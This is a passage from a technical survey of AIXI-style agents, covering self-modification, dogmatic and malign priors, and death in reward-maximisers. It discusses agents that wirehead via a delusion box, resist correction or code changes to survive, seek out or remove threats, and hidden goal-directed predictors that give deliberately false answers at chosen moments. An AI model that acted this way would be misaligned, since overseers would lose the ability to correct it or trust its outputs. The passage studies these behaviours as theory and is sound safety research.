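Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. One such agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and a chain of policies, each of which hands over to the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies choose the good action and all the later ones choose the bad action, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onwards. At step 1, the rewards after step 66 are worth only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or 0.0096, so losing them is within the agent's tolerance of 0.01.

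An ε-optimizer that could not modify itself would avoid this outcome. At step 67 the same planner would compare the two actions again. The bad action would now lose a whole point, a hundred times the tolerance, so the planner would choose the good one. Self-modification lets the agent commit to late mistakes in advance, while discounting still makes the loss look small.

The bound also applies only to an average over what might happen. Suppose the first percept has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a red light. An agent could adopt a successor that behaves perfectly unless it sees the red light, after which it does everything wrong. The successor loses 9 points if the light appears, but the expected loss is only 0.009 points.

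This deterioration matters little by the agent's own standards at step 1, because its total discounted loss is never more than ε. It does matter to people who care about step 67 as much as step 1. Tětek and colleagues point out that designers often introduce discounting only to make planning manageable, in which case they do care about the later steps. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and an ε that is the same share of the maximum, the loss can't become total until step 689.

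All of these figures are for the worst case, meaning the worst successor that the agent's tolerance would allow. There may be thousands of better successors within the same tolerance, and nobody has shown that a planner with small, random errors would tend to pick the disastrous one. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models of error would lead to similar long-run behaviour, but leave the analysis of random planning errors to future research.

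### Errors that do not grow

An agent can also plan perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge. Theorem 16 still applies relative to the agent's own beliefs. The agent wants its successors to share its utility function and beliefs, including the errors in them, so it passes the errors on without making them worse.

For an error of up to 0.01 in the utility of each step, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} = \frac{0.02}{0.1} = 0.2$$

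The errors can add up to 0.1 over the agent's future, and the agent might overrate one plan by 0.1 while underrating a better one by 0.1.

An equal error in beliefs can cost more:

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)} = 20 - 18.35 \approx 1.65$$

Here ε limits how far the agent's predicted probabilities for the next percept can be from the true ones. A 1% error at each step accumulates, because once the real history departs from the predicted one, everything afterward can differ too. Even so, the bound is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The bound for planning errors overtakes the one for utility at step 30 and the one for beliefs at step 50.

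A wrong discount factor can cause a very large loss even if the error doesn't grow over time. An agent that uses 0.9 where 0.99 would be right can lose about 87 of a possible 100 points, because it would give up all later reward for the reward from its first six or seven steps.

It doesn't help much either if the errors in knowledge are random. In examples that Tětek and colleagues constructed, random errors of 0.01 caused an expected loss of 0.05 when they were in utility and at least 0.11 when they were in beliefs.

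### Which value function MC-AIXI computes

Neither paper discusses MC-AIXI, and no published experiment appears to have given an MC-AIXI agent a way to rewrite its own planner. The analysis below is inferred from how the agent works.

Its search algorithm, ρUCT, estimates the value of each future as if the agent will keep choosing well, so the estimates move towards what Veness and colleagues call "the maximum attainable future reward if the agent acted optimally". Nothing the agent does in a simulated future can change who makes the later choices. This way of valuing futures is the ignorant value function, and Everitt and colleagues say that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves typically use it.

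Suppose a gridworld has a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 per cycle. The short route takes three moves, but it crosses a tile that replaces the agent's planner with a program that does nothing. The detour takes five moves. With a horizon of 12 cycles, ρUCT values the short route at 9 and the detour at 7, so it takes the short route and gets no reward. More samples would only make it choose this route more reliably. Tětek and colleagues' bounds do not cover this case, because they assume an agent that values its future realistically. An agent that is ignorant of how self-modification will change its behavior can lose all its future reward in one step, even without a planning error.

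MC-AIXI-CTW would not learn from experience to avoid the tile, even if the game restarted many times. Its context trees predict percepts and take the agent's actions as given. After crossing the tile, the agent stands still and earns nothing, which is what its model predicts for an agent that stands still. If the tile jammed the agent's wheels instead, the agent would keep issuing commands to move, and the trees could learn that the commands no longer work. Self-AIXI, which predicts its own actions, might also learn from restarts that it stops moving after the tile.

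A programmer could make the search realistic by recording which policy would be choosing actions at each point of a simulated future and using that policy's actions. This adds little computation if the replacement is a simple program, but if it is another planner, the agent has to run a search within its search. In the cheese maze, with a horizon of eight and 500 samples per search, predicting seven later decisions in every sample would take 1.75 million sampled futures instead of 500, so a move that took half a second would take about half an hour.

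Sampling error would become the main concern for such a repaired agent. Rewards are bounded, so the agent can't lose more than the total available reward, but an ε that large guarantees nothing. No smaller bound is known for a finite number of samples, so some chance of a serious mistake may remain in every cycle.

An ordinary agent can often recover from a bad move, but a bad self-modification may be permanent. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making one per cycle, 63% of agents will have done so by cycle 1,000, and over 99% by cycle 5,000. An agent that explores at random would get there far sooner. If one of its four available actions were a permanent, harmful modification, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of avoiding that action for 24 cycles.

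The search would also underestimate how much the agent could lose by modifying itself. Because ρUCT ends its simulated futures with random actions, it may rate a successor that does nothing as hardly worse than an unmodified agent.

### A horizon that moves forward

Both theorems assume that the agent's preferences are consistent over time. Discounting by a constant factor ensures this, and so does planning up to a fixed last cycle, as in AIXI's original formula. MC-AIXI instead plans a fixed number of cycles ahead of the current one, so the last cycle it considers moves forward as it acts.

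This gives even a perfect, realistic planner a reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent plans only for the current cycle and the next one. In cycle 2, it will be able to take a reward of 1 immediately or wait for a reward of 3 in cycle 3. It will then be planning for cycles 2 and 3, so it will decide to wait. In cycle 1, however, it considers only cycles 1 and 2, so waiting appears to earn nothing. If it can rewrite itself in cycle 1 to take the immediate reward, it will, and it will end up with 1 instead of 3.

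The agent also ignores any damage beyond its horizon. With a horizon of eight cycles, it values a successor that works well for eight cycles and then stops forever as much as one that keeps working. Tětek and colleagues studied a similar impatience, but their result that the loss stays constant depends on discounting by a constant factor, so it doesn't carry over to a short horizon.

### AIXItl and programs that change themselves

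A candidate program in AIXItl may rewrite its own instructions as it runs. Mathematically, it is still a single policy, because it produces one action for each history. Its rating must not exceed its value $V^p_\xi(h)$, which covers everything the program will do, including after the rewrite. If a program will make itself useless after ten cycles, no valid rating can include the good work it would otherwise have done. AIXItl's proofs therefore account realistically for candidates' self-modification.

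Like MC-AIXI, AIXItl has no knowledge of its own machinery, so its ratings of candidates do not account for changes to that machinery. If an action would wipe the memory where AIXItl stores its candidates, the value of a candidate that takes this action is still calculated as though the candidate would go on acting afterwards. The rating can therefore include reward that AIXItl will not be able to collect.

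AIXItl has some protection against compounding errors as long as its machinery stays intact. It compares all its candidate programs again in every cycle, so a program that starts to do badly stays in control only if no other candidate can justify a higher rating. An ε-optimizer that modifies itself may no longer have a sound planner to make such comparisons.

### Changing only after a proof

AIXItl can never change its proof checker. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, which can rewrite all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which could be AIXItl, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, initial code, goal and what it may assume about its environment. While the first program runs, the machine looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected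 utility than continuing to search. It makes the rewrite only if it finds such a proof.

A proof that the machine should switch now shows that waiting is not worth it, because the option to keep searching includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. The proof must also account for any further rewrites that the new program will make. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the machine values its future realistically.

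A Gödel machine's guarantee is that each rewrite is better than carrying on, not that the machine is close to optimal. If it finds no proofs, it remains as bad as it was at the start. Some improvements may be unprovable because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and others may have proofs too long for the machine to find.

Proving that a change is beneficial also doesn't ensure that the machine will keep serving its designers' purpose. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that rewards repeating the same "pleasure center-activating action" as fast as possible. The machine might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher, to repeat the action faster.

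Whether the machine accepts a rewrite that causes losses later also depends on its utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example adds up rewards over the machine's whole lifetime without discounting, so a loss at step 67 counts in full. With a discount factor of 0.9, a rewrite that gained 0.01 immediately but made the machine useless from step 67 onwards would still score slightly higher than no rewrite. The machine could adopt it if it could also prove that waiting for a better one would lose too much reward.

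Real hardware makes errors, and Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine might have to settle for statements that are true with a certain probability. A long series of rewrites then needs a limit on the total risk of error. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives such a rule for agent harnesses, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools. The harness accepts a revision only if a cautious estimate of its gain passes a threshold, and the analysis adds up the chances of error over the run. If the threshold is 0.01 and none of the estimates fails, 20 accepted revisions improve expected reward by at least 0.2. The guarantee requires the tasks to keep coming from the same distribution, and they may not if the agent changes its own surroundings.

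There is a little evidence about what happens without such a rule. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), coding agents began with different written statements of values and could revise them in every iteration. Across six groups of ten runs, the spread in average final scores was a third of the spread with fixed statements. On a preliminary reading, the revised statements had become longer and more specific to the task. Omohundro's argument would predict that agents guard their initial values, and these agents evidently did not. But they were not maximizing a utility function defined by those values, and the scores measured how well they coded, so the experiment tests neither Theorem 16 nor the bounds on ε-optimizers.

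### Agents bent on survival

Ring and Orseau consider a reward-seeking agent that has a delusion box and whose code the environment can read and rewrite. In each cycle the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run. The agent accounts for this when it plans, so it is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 in every cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They work out a special case in which the environment can replace the reward-seeker's program with only one other, a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original program sets the box to report 1. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function. They also have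 the same horizon, so they behave identically.

The argument covers an agent that already knows its environment and plans perfectly. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, and they think the result has broader implications for real reward-seekers, but they prove neither. The prediction-seeker would also want to survive, but using the box cuts off the information about the world that it needs to avoid threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

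An MC-AIXI agent would protect a tampered reward sensor but not its own planner. If a guard in a gridworld could repair the sensor after the agent had tampered with it, the repair would lower the agent's rewards, so an agent whose hypotheses included the guard would have a reason to avoid it. If the guard instead replaced the agent's planner with the simpleton, ρUCT would give the agent no reason to avoid the guard, because it plans as though the agent could set the box back to 1 in the next cycle. The equivalence with a survival agent therefore fails for MC-AIXI, even with unlimited samples.

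Because of the same ignorance, MC-AIXI has no reason to resist a programmer who wants to change its code, unless it expects the change to reduce the reward in its percepts. This makes the agent easier to correct, but only as a side effect of a missing piece in its planner. Adding that piece to stop the agent from damaging itself would also give it a motive to resist correction.

The code of Ring and Orseau's agent is part of the environment, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment executes it. The environment can rewrite the code but can't slow down the device or cut off its power. The agent can also compute its exact best action in every cycle, which no program can do. A computable agent in the same position would have to defend its processor and electricity supply as well as its code, and its planning would be subject to the errors that Tětek and colleagues describe.

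## Dependence on the prior: dogmatic beliefs and malign hypotheses

An agent that makes no planning errors can still act badly if it starts with bad beliefs. AIXI's starting beliefs depend on the universal computer $U$ that runs its hypotheses, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence and incomputability as the two well-known problems with Solomonoff's theory. The usual reply to the first problem is that different universal priors converge as more data arrive.

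That reply works for pure prediction. When a Solomonoff predictor predicts a computable sequence, switching to another universal computer changes its number of mistakes by at most a constant. But AIXI also acts, and the data it gets depend on its actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show that the choice of computer can determine almost everything the agent does.

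### A prior that punishes every deviation

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ they choose. They start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and add an environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ produces percepts exactly as $\xi$ predicts. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. For any small number $\varepsilon$, the new mixture is

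$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every environment that had some weight in $\xi$ still has some in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture too.

Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, and suppose that the agent expects an average reward of 0.3 from following $\pi$. Its probability for $\nu$ is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 99%. If it deviates, it earns nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 otherwise, so deviating is worth at most

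$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \approx 0.0099$$

The agent therefore does what $\pi$ would do. Leike and Hutter prove that this is the only optimal choice whenever the expected value of following $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$. AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only if it expects almost no value from following it, and so would lose little by deviating.

An agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ cycles is even easier to manipulate. For any policy, even an incomputable one, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it. Another prior, the "indifference prior", makes every policy optimal. If the agent has two possible actions, the universal machine that defines this prior uses the first $m$ bits of each program to decide which of the agent's $m$ actions to swap for the other one. All $2^m$ swap patterns have equal weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same mixture of outcomes. The agent's behaviour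 then depends only on how it breaks ties.

Leike and Hutter call the computers behind these priors unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by calculating how readily universal computers simulate each other and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept a computer only if it can imitate a trusted reference computer with a short translation program. Someone still has to choose the reference computer, and the test doesn't exclude the dogmatic computer, which needs only 7 extra bits to run the reference computer's programs when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The translation in the other direction is also short if $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

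### Why more data does not help

The agent's probability for $\nu$ stays at 99% however much experience it gathers, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows $\pi$. A single deviation could distinguish them, but the agent never deviates. A predictor does not have this problem, because it sees the next bit whether or not it guessed correctly.

The standard convergence theorem still applies, so the agent learns to predict its own rewards, but it may do worse than chance. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ averages a reward of 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

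An agent that plans only one step ahead escapes this trap. Whenever $\pi$ is about to make a mistake, the agent expects almost no reward from following $\pi$ and loses nothing by trying something else.

The dependence on beliefs remains in more recent theory. When the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe interact with each other, each agent's policy converges to nearly the best response to its own subjective beliefs.

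### Optimality that excludes nothing

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Hutter's result does not guarantee a minimum quality for AIXI, whichever universal prior it uses.

The proof gives each policy a "buddy" environment. Suppose another policy seems to dominate a policy $\pi$, and consider a history after which the two would act differently. The buddy environment replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and reward 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it does not dominate $\pi$. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only needs to store a finite history and one action.

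With a small hypothesis class, Pareto optimality can again rule out some policies. In the standard *AIXIjs* gridworld, the agent receives a penalty of 10 for bumping into a wall and 1 for standing still on an empty tile. Bumping into the same wall forever does worse than standing still in every grid in the class, so that policy is not Pareto optimal. This is a very weak requirement, and it applies only to worlds that the designer thought to include.

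The dogmatic prior also undermines a proposed measure of intelligence. Shane Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of a policy as its expected value under a universal mixture:

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

AIXI has the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the test. If AIXI instead has a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, its score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. AIXI can also score badly with its prior unchanged, if the test gives most of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell (reward 0 forever) and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever.

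Even on a fair test, a high score would be little evidence of how an approximation behaves later. Leike and Hutter point out that a lookup table of AIXI's early actions can score almost as well as AIXI. With a discount factor of 0.99, a program that stores the first 299 actions scores within 0.05 of AIXI, whatever it does afterwards.

### Trapped by imaginary traps

Aslanides tested a dogmatic prior in *AIXIjs*. The agent started in the corner of a gridworld and believed that the adjacent tiles were probably traps. The penalty would be 5 per step forever in a trap, but was only 1 per step for waiting in the corner. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation, so it never found this out and collected no positive reward.

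Aslanides does not give the exact probability of a trap, but it is easy to work out how high it has to be. Let $q$ be that probability and $V$ the value of six trap-free steps, since the planner looks six steps ahead. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worth −6 and moving is worth $(1-q)V - 30q$. The agent therefore stays put when

$$q > \frac{V+6}{V+30}$$

| What the agent expects from six trap-free steps | $V$ | Stays put if the trap probability exceeds |
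|---|---|---|
| Only empty tiles | −6 | 0 |
| A dispenser on one of 60 equally likely tiles | about 16 | 0.48 |
| The equivalent of one average dispenser reward | 75 | 0.77 |
| An average dispenser reward on every step | 450 | 0.95 |

Here the short horizon makes the agent more timid. Suppose an agent plans 299 steps ahead and expects to find the dispenser after 100 steps, then collect an average of 75 per step. It would leave the corner unless the probability of a trap was above 93%. An agent that plans only six steps ahead might stay once that probability reached 48%, because most of what it would gain by exploring lies beyond its horizon. Above 95%, no horizon is long enough to make moving worthwhile, because the agent can never average more than 75 per step.

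The experiment confirms that the mechanism in Leike and Hutter's proof also works in a program with a short horizon and an approximate planner. It does not show how likely a universal prior is to produce such a belief, because Aslanides wrote the hypotheses and their probabilities by hand.

In another *AIXIjs* experiment, the agent acts on the simplest hypothesis that its observations have not ruled out. Aslanides ranked the hypotheses by tile number, so the agent began by assuming that the dispenser was on its starting tile. A dispenser gives no reward a quarter of the time, so each step without a reward divides the probability of this hypothesis by four but never makes it zero. The agent therefore waited there for the whole simulation. Aslanides notes that in a long enough run, the computer would round the probability down to zero and the agent would move on. In double-precision arithmetic,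 that would take over 500 steps.

Rounding would end this agent's fixation, which would last forever under exact arithmetic. Rounding would not help an agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, because that agent's probability for hell never shrinks.

### Context trees and AIXItl

Leike and Hutter say their result extends beyond universal priors to any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to the agent's actions. Any such mixture can become dogmatic if someone is free to change its weights. They name one notable exception, the class of all ergodic Markov decision processes, if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the current state determines what can happen next, and the agent can recover from any mistake. The exception does not cover MC-AIXI because its horizon is fixed and short.

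No published work appears to examine whether context-tree weighting can be dogmatic. The weights in the standard version are fixed, and they contain no strong fear of the unknown. A new leaf gives a reward bit of 1 a probability of 1/2. If an untried action leads to a new leaf, that leaf's probability of six zeros in a row is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{9}{10}\cdot\tfrac{11}{12} \approx 0.23$$

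The dogmatic prior's 99% belief in permanent hell is far more extreme. Trees that ignore the action predict that an untried action will turn out about as well as the agent's other actions have. An agent that earns little will therefore find untried actions attractive, while one that already earns 0.9 per cycle may not try them.

A designer could still make a context-tree agent dogmatic by adding one hand-written environment to its mixture. This environment would copy the context trees' predictions until the agent deviated from $\pi$, and then give no reward. The proof still works because it requires only identical predictions along $\pi$'s path and a value that averages over the hypotheses. Leike later adapted the proof to classes that do not contain their own mixture, by giving each environment a heavily weighted copy that punishes deviation.

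Planning errors would rarely make the agent abandon $\pi$. In the earlier example, following $\pi$ was worth 0.3 and deviating at most 0.0099, so a planner could misjudge both values by 0.14 and still follow $\pi$. An ε-optimizer also follows $\pi$ if its tolerance is below 0.29. Random exploration is much more effective. The added environment gives zero probability to any reward after a deviation, so a single reward after a random deviation refutes that environment.

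AIXItl inherits the problem from AIXI because its value function uses the same universal mixture, and hence the same computer. With a dogmatic prior, a candidate program that is about to deviate from $\pi$ cannot have a valid rating above 0.0099. A candidate that follows $\pi$ outranks it if it can justify a rating of just over 3% of its true value of 0.3. AIXItl could obey $\pi$ even if none of its candidates ever simulated hell, because no valid rating can include reward that the dogmatic mixture does not support.

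### Thompson sampling

One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time and draws again after each effective horizon. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a dogmatic agent that worked like this would have a probability of about 1 in 101 per draw of getting a hypothesis without hell. If the agent keeps each hypothesis for 299 steps, it will take about 30,000 steps on average to draw such a hypothesis. If the best policy for that hypothesis deviates from $\pi$ and earns any reward, the agent permanently rules out the possibility that deviating leads to hell.

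*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that this method works for any countable class that contains the true environment. The proof starts from the fact that, in the long run, the hypotheses that keep some probability agree about the consequences of the agent's behaviour. Under Thompson sampling, that behaviour includes the best policy for each of these hypotheses, since the agent might draw any of them.

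Suppose each surviving hypothesis has a probability of at least $w$. The agent has a probability of at least $w^2$ of drawing a particular hypothesis twice in a row, which keeps it on that hypothesis's policy long enough to cover a full horizon from any starting point. If two hypotheses' predictions about the results of that policy differ by $x$, their predictions about the results of the agent's actual behaviour must differ by at least $w^2x$. The difference for actual behaviour shrinks to zero, so $x$ does too.

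The hypothesis the agent has drawn therefore comes to give nearly the same values as the true environment for both the policy that is best under the hypothesis and the policy that is best in the true environment. Under the hypothesis, the first policy is at least as good as the second, so it must be nearly optimal in the true environment.

The theorem guarantees that the expected shortfall from optimal performance approaches zero, but not how fast. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. They also prove that the total reward the agent forfeits grows more slowly than time, but only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

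In practice, Thompson sampling did badly in *AIXIjs*. In 50 runs on the standard gridworld, the agent never found the dispenser before step 50. Aslanides gives two reasons. First, the agent draws a tile, acts as if the dispenser is there, walks to it and waits until the next draw, typically after 10 to 15 cycles. Four cycles without a reward would have been enough to rule the tile out with more than 99% confidence. Second, if the agent draws a tile beyond its planning horizon, it does nothing useful until the next draw. A shorter horizon would waste less time on each wrong guess, but would put more tiles out of reach.

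The comparison with MC-AIXI was not entirely fair to Thompson sampling, because both agents had the same number of samples per move. Thompson sampling plans with one hypothesis instead of the whole mixture, so each of its samples takes much less computation. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) also ran both agents with a horizon of ten and a limit of 100 milliseconds per move. The gap narrowed, but MC-AIXI still did better.

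These experiments used a uniform prior, so the agents had no false belief in traps to overcome, which is where Thompson sampling should have the advantage. A better test would run both agents with that false belief. If the Thompson sampling agent believed in traps with 90% probability and drew its hypotheses independently, it would draw one without traps about one time in ten and probably leave the corner within a few hundred steps.

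### Simulators inside the prior

A dogmatic prior needs someone to choose a bad computer. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that even an ordinary universal prior may be "malign", because some of its hypotheses contain agents who want to manipulate whoever relies on it. Mark Xu fleshed out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and Cole Wyeth reassessed it in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). In outline:

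1. A decision maker uses the universal prior to predict what will happen next.
2. Some short program describes a different universe, with simple laws, in which intelligent life evolves.
3. Its inhabitants want to influence other universes and realize that important decision makers there may use the universal prior.
4. They simulate such decision makers, giving them the same observations as the real ones. Around an important decision, they change the simulation to suit their own purposes.
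5. "Run this universe and print what the simulated decision maker sees" is itself a program. It fits all the real decision maker's data so far, so the universal prior gives it weight, and its next prediction is whatever the simulators have chosen.

The simulators' program could be shorter than a direct description of the real universe, even though it has to describe an extra universe first. The direct description also has to specify where in the universe the observations come from, since they could otherwise come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. The simulators' program can leave out much of this information because the simulators are interested only in decision makers. Wyeth concludes that the argument largely depends on whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to describe than the decision maker's location does.

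The weights depend heavily on these lengths, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If the location takes 100 bits, and the simulators' laws and the remaining details take 95, the malign program is 5 bits shorter than the honest one and has 32 times its weight. If the laws and details take 115 bits instead, the malign program has less than 1/32,000 of the honest program's weight. The two cases differ by only 20 bits, and nobody can estimate either length to within that margin.

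Wei Dai describes a case more favourable to the simulators. Suppose both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. The simulators run a trillion copies of the decision maker's world, each with about the same weight as the original, so the copies together outweigh it. However, specifying one copy out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a trillion. Running more copies therefore helps the simulators only if some copies are easier to specify than others.

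### Objections to the argument

Wyeth was initially sceptical because believing in a simulation is not a mistake if the evidence really suggests one. He changed his mind because Solomonoff's theory doesn't take into account that the predictor is running on a computer somewhere in the universe. The predictor would assign too low a probability to being inside a robot, which could make it overestimate the probability that it is in a simulation.

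He still thinks the simulators need a lot of luck. Their universe must have simple laws and produce intelligent life fairly early, since it takes more bits to specify a very late moment. They must care about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to do it. If several civilizations attempt this, they may need to coordinate without being able to observe each other. The decision maker's universe should also be simple, or the simulators will have to simulate far more candidates to include it.

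The simulators also lose credibility each time an important moment passes without an intervention. A program has to specify when the intervention happens, and few moments have short descriptions. For example, fewer than 1,024 can be described in under ten bits. The decision maker will therefore eventually learn that interventions do not happen, although Wyeth thinks the fear of them could affect its decisions for many years. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

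A commenter on Wyeth's post objects that a decision maker who believes it is in a simulation still knows nothing about what the simulators want, since they could want anything. Wyeth replies that the simulators' values might have some regularities that push in a common direction. Another commenter suggests that a better decision theory would refuse to give in to simulators. But an agent needs beliefs about its situation before any decision theory can recommend an action, and the prior has already shaped those beliefs.

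*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different difficulty. The simulators live in a computable universe, so they cannot calculate the universal prior. For the argument to work, understanding a prior well enough to control it must take less computing power than using it. A reply in the discussion points out that such gaps are common, because different algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. That makes the gap plausible for the simulators but does not establish it. The debate has since slowed. As of mid-2026, none of the ten posts in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* collection were from that year.

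### Limits on computing time

The universal prior does not penalize slow programs. A program that computes the simulators' universe loses no weight even if that universe runs for billions of years and contains a trillion other worlds. A computable agent cannot run programs that slow, so the argument could fail at step 2 or step 5.

One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes considering only programs up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time. This limit would exclude any program that has to simulate a civilization. Another commenter points out that it would also exclude an exact simulation of the real universe, so the predictor would have to rely on fast approximations. Some of these might be predictors with goals of their own. Such a program could predict accurately for years and give a false answer only when that would serve its goals.

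The two commenters disagree about whether a mathematical guarantee rules this out. Under this guarantee, the predictor's total error exceeds that of any program within the limits by at most that program's length in bits. If the best honest program is 1,000 bits long, the predictor can accumulate at most 1,000 bits more error than that program. A false prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits of error, so the bound allows a hundred of them. The bound limits how often the predictor can be badly wrong but not when, and a few well-timed errors might be enough. The sceptic said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bounds exclude such programs.

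A speed prior, an idea Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, penalizes slow programs instead of banning them. One version divides each program's weight by its running time, so doubling the time reduces the weight as much as making the program one bit longer. A program that needs $10^{100}$ steps is then penalized by about 332 bits relative to one that needs a single step.

This penalty also applies to the honest simulation of the real universe. If the simulators' program takes 1,000 times as long, it falls behind the honest one by only 10 more bits. Fast approximations can beat both by hundreds of bits. A speed prior therefore makes simulated civilizations much less influential, but a small, fast predictor with its own goals could still do well.

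*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) proves that a predictor based on one speed prior does nearly as well as Solomonoff's when the data come from a process computable in polynomial time. Calculating this prior can take doubly exponential time. Schmidhuber's speed prior takes only exponential time, but has no known error bound unless the data come from a similar prior. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* uses a simpler version with programs of a fixed length. This version is computable, but isn't guaranteed to converge to the full speed prior.

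The simulators keep all their weight in AIXItl's value function, which has no time limit. Suppose they and the ordinary hypotheses each have half the weight. Obeying the simulators earns 0.6 according to the ordinary hypotheses and 1 in the simulation, while disobeying earns 0.8 and 0 respectively. AIXI values obedience at 0.8 and disobedience at 0.4, so it obeys.

An AIXItl candidate can include the simulators' reward in its rating only if it can simulate their universe within $t$ steps or find a provable shortcut. If no candidate can, obedience is rated at most 0.3. The ordinary hypotheses allow disobedience a rating of up to 0.4, so AIXItl disobeys if a candidate can justify a rating above 0.3 for it. With a large enough $t$, AIXItl would obey. A time limit can thus keep the simulators' reward from influencing AIXItl, but it doesn't protect against a dogmatic prior, because candidates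 can rate obedience to $\pi$ without simulating the punishment.

For MC-AIXI, the argument fails at step 2. A context tree that predicts by counting what followed the last 96 bits or fewer cannot contain a simulated civilization, and neither can a list of possible dispenser locations. A richer class of programs would not necessarily include one either, because simulating a universe takes so much computation. A program that predicts well and has goals of its own could be far smaller, so expanding the class might add such a program long before it added a simulated civilization.

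## Death and dangerous exploration

A context-tree agent also differs from AIXI in that its probabilities always add up to one, whereas AIXI's can add up to less because its mixture is a semimeasure. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

### Missing probability as death

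By death they mean that the agent sees no more percepts and takes no more actions. A policy chooses an action only after a percept, so if no percept arrives, the interaction stops. After history $h$ and action $a$, the probability of death in an environment $\nu$ is

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 for the only two percepts, as before, the chance of death is 10%.

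A dead agent receives no reward. Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximiser therefore behaves as if death were an ordinary state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. This holds because adding such a state to the environment only adds terms equal to zero to the value of each policy. An agent can thus respond to a risk of death without an explicit concept of death. But the value of death is fixed at 0, whatever the agent's other rewards are.

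### Shifting the rewards

Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but it can when the agent can die, because the reward for death stays at 0. Suppose an agent has ten cycles left and can either work, for a reward of 0.5 per cycle, or jump off a cliff and die at once. Working earns a total of 5, so an agent that maximizes total reward works. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers that total to −5 but leaves death at 0, so the agent jumps.

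| Rewards | Value of working | Value of jumping | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 5 | 0 | Works |
| Between −1 and 0, with death as missing probability | −5 | 0 | Jumps |
| Between −1 and 0, with death as an ordinary state at the lowest reward | −5 | −10 | Works |

Martin and colleagues prove this reversal for an agent that knows its environment. If no reward is negative and the agent can still earn something, it never takes an action that means certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The last row of the table shows that the reversal comes from the missing probability. When death is an ordinary state, its reward shifts with all the others, so there is no reversal.

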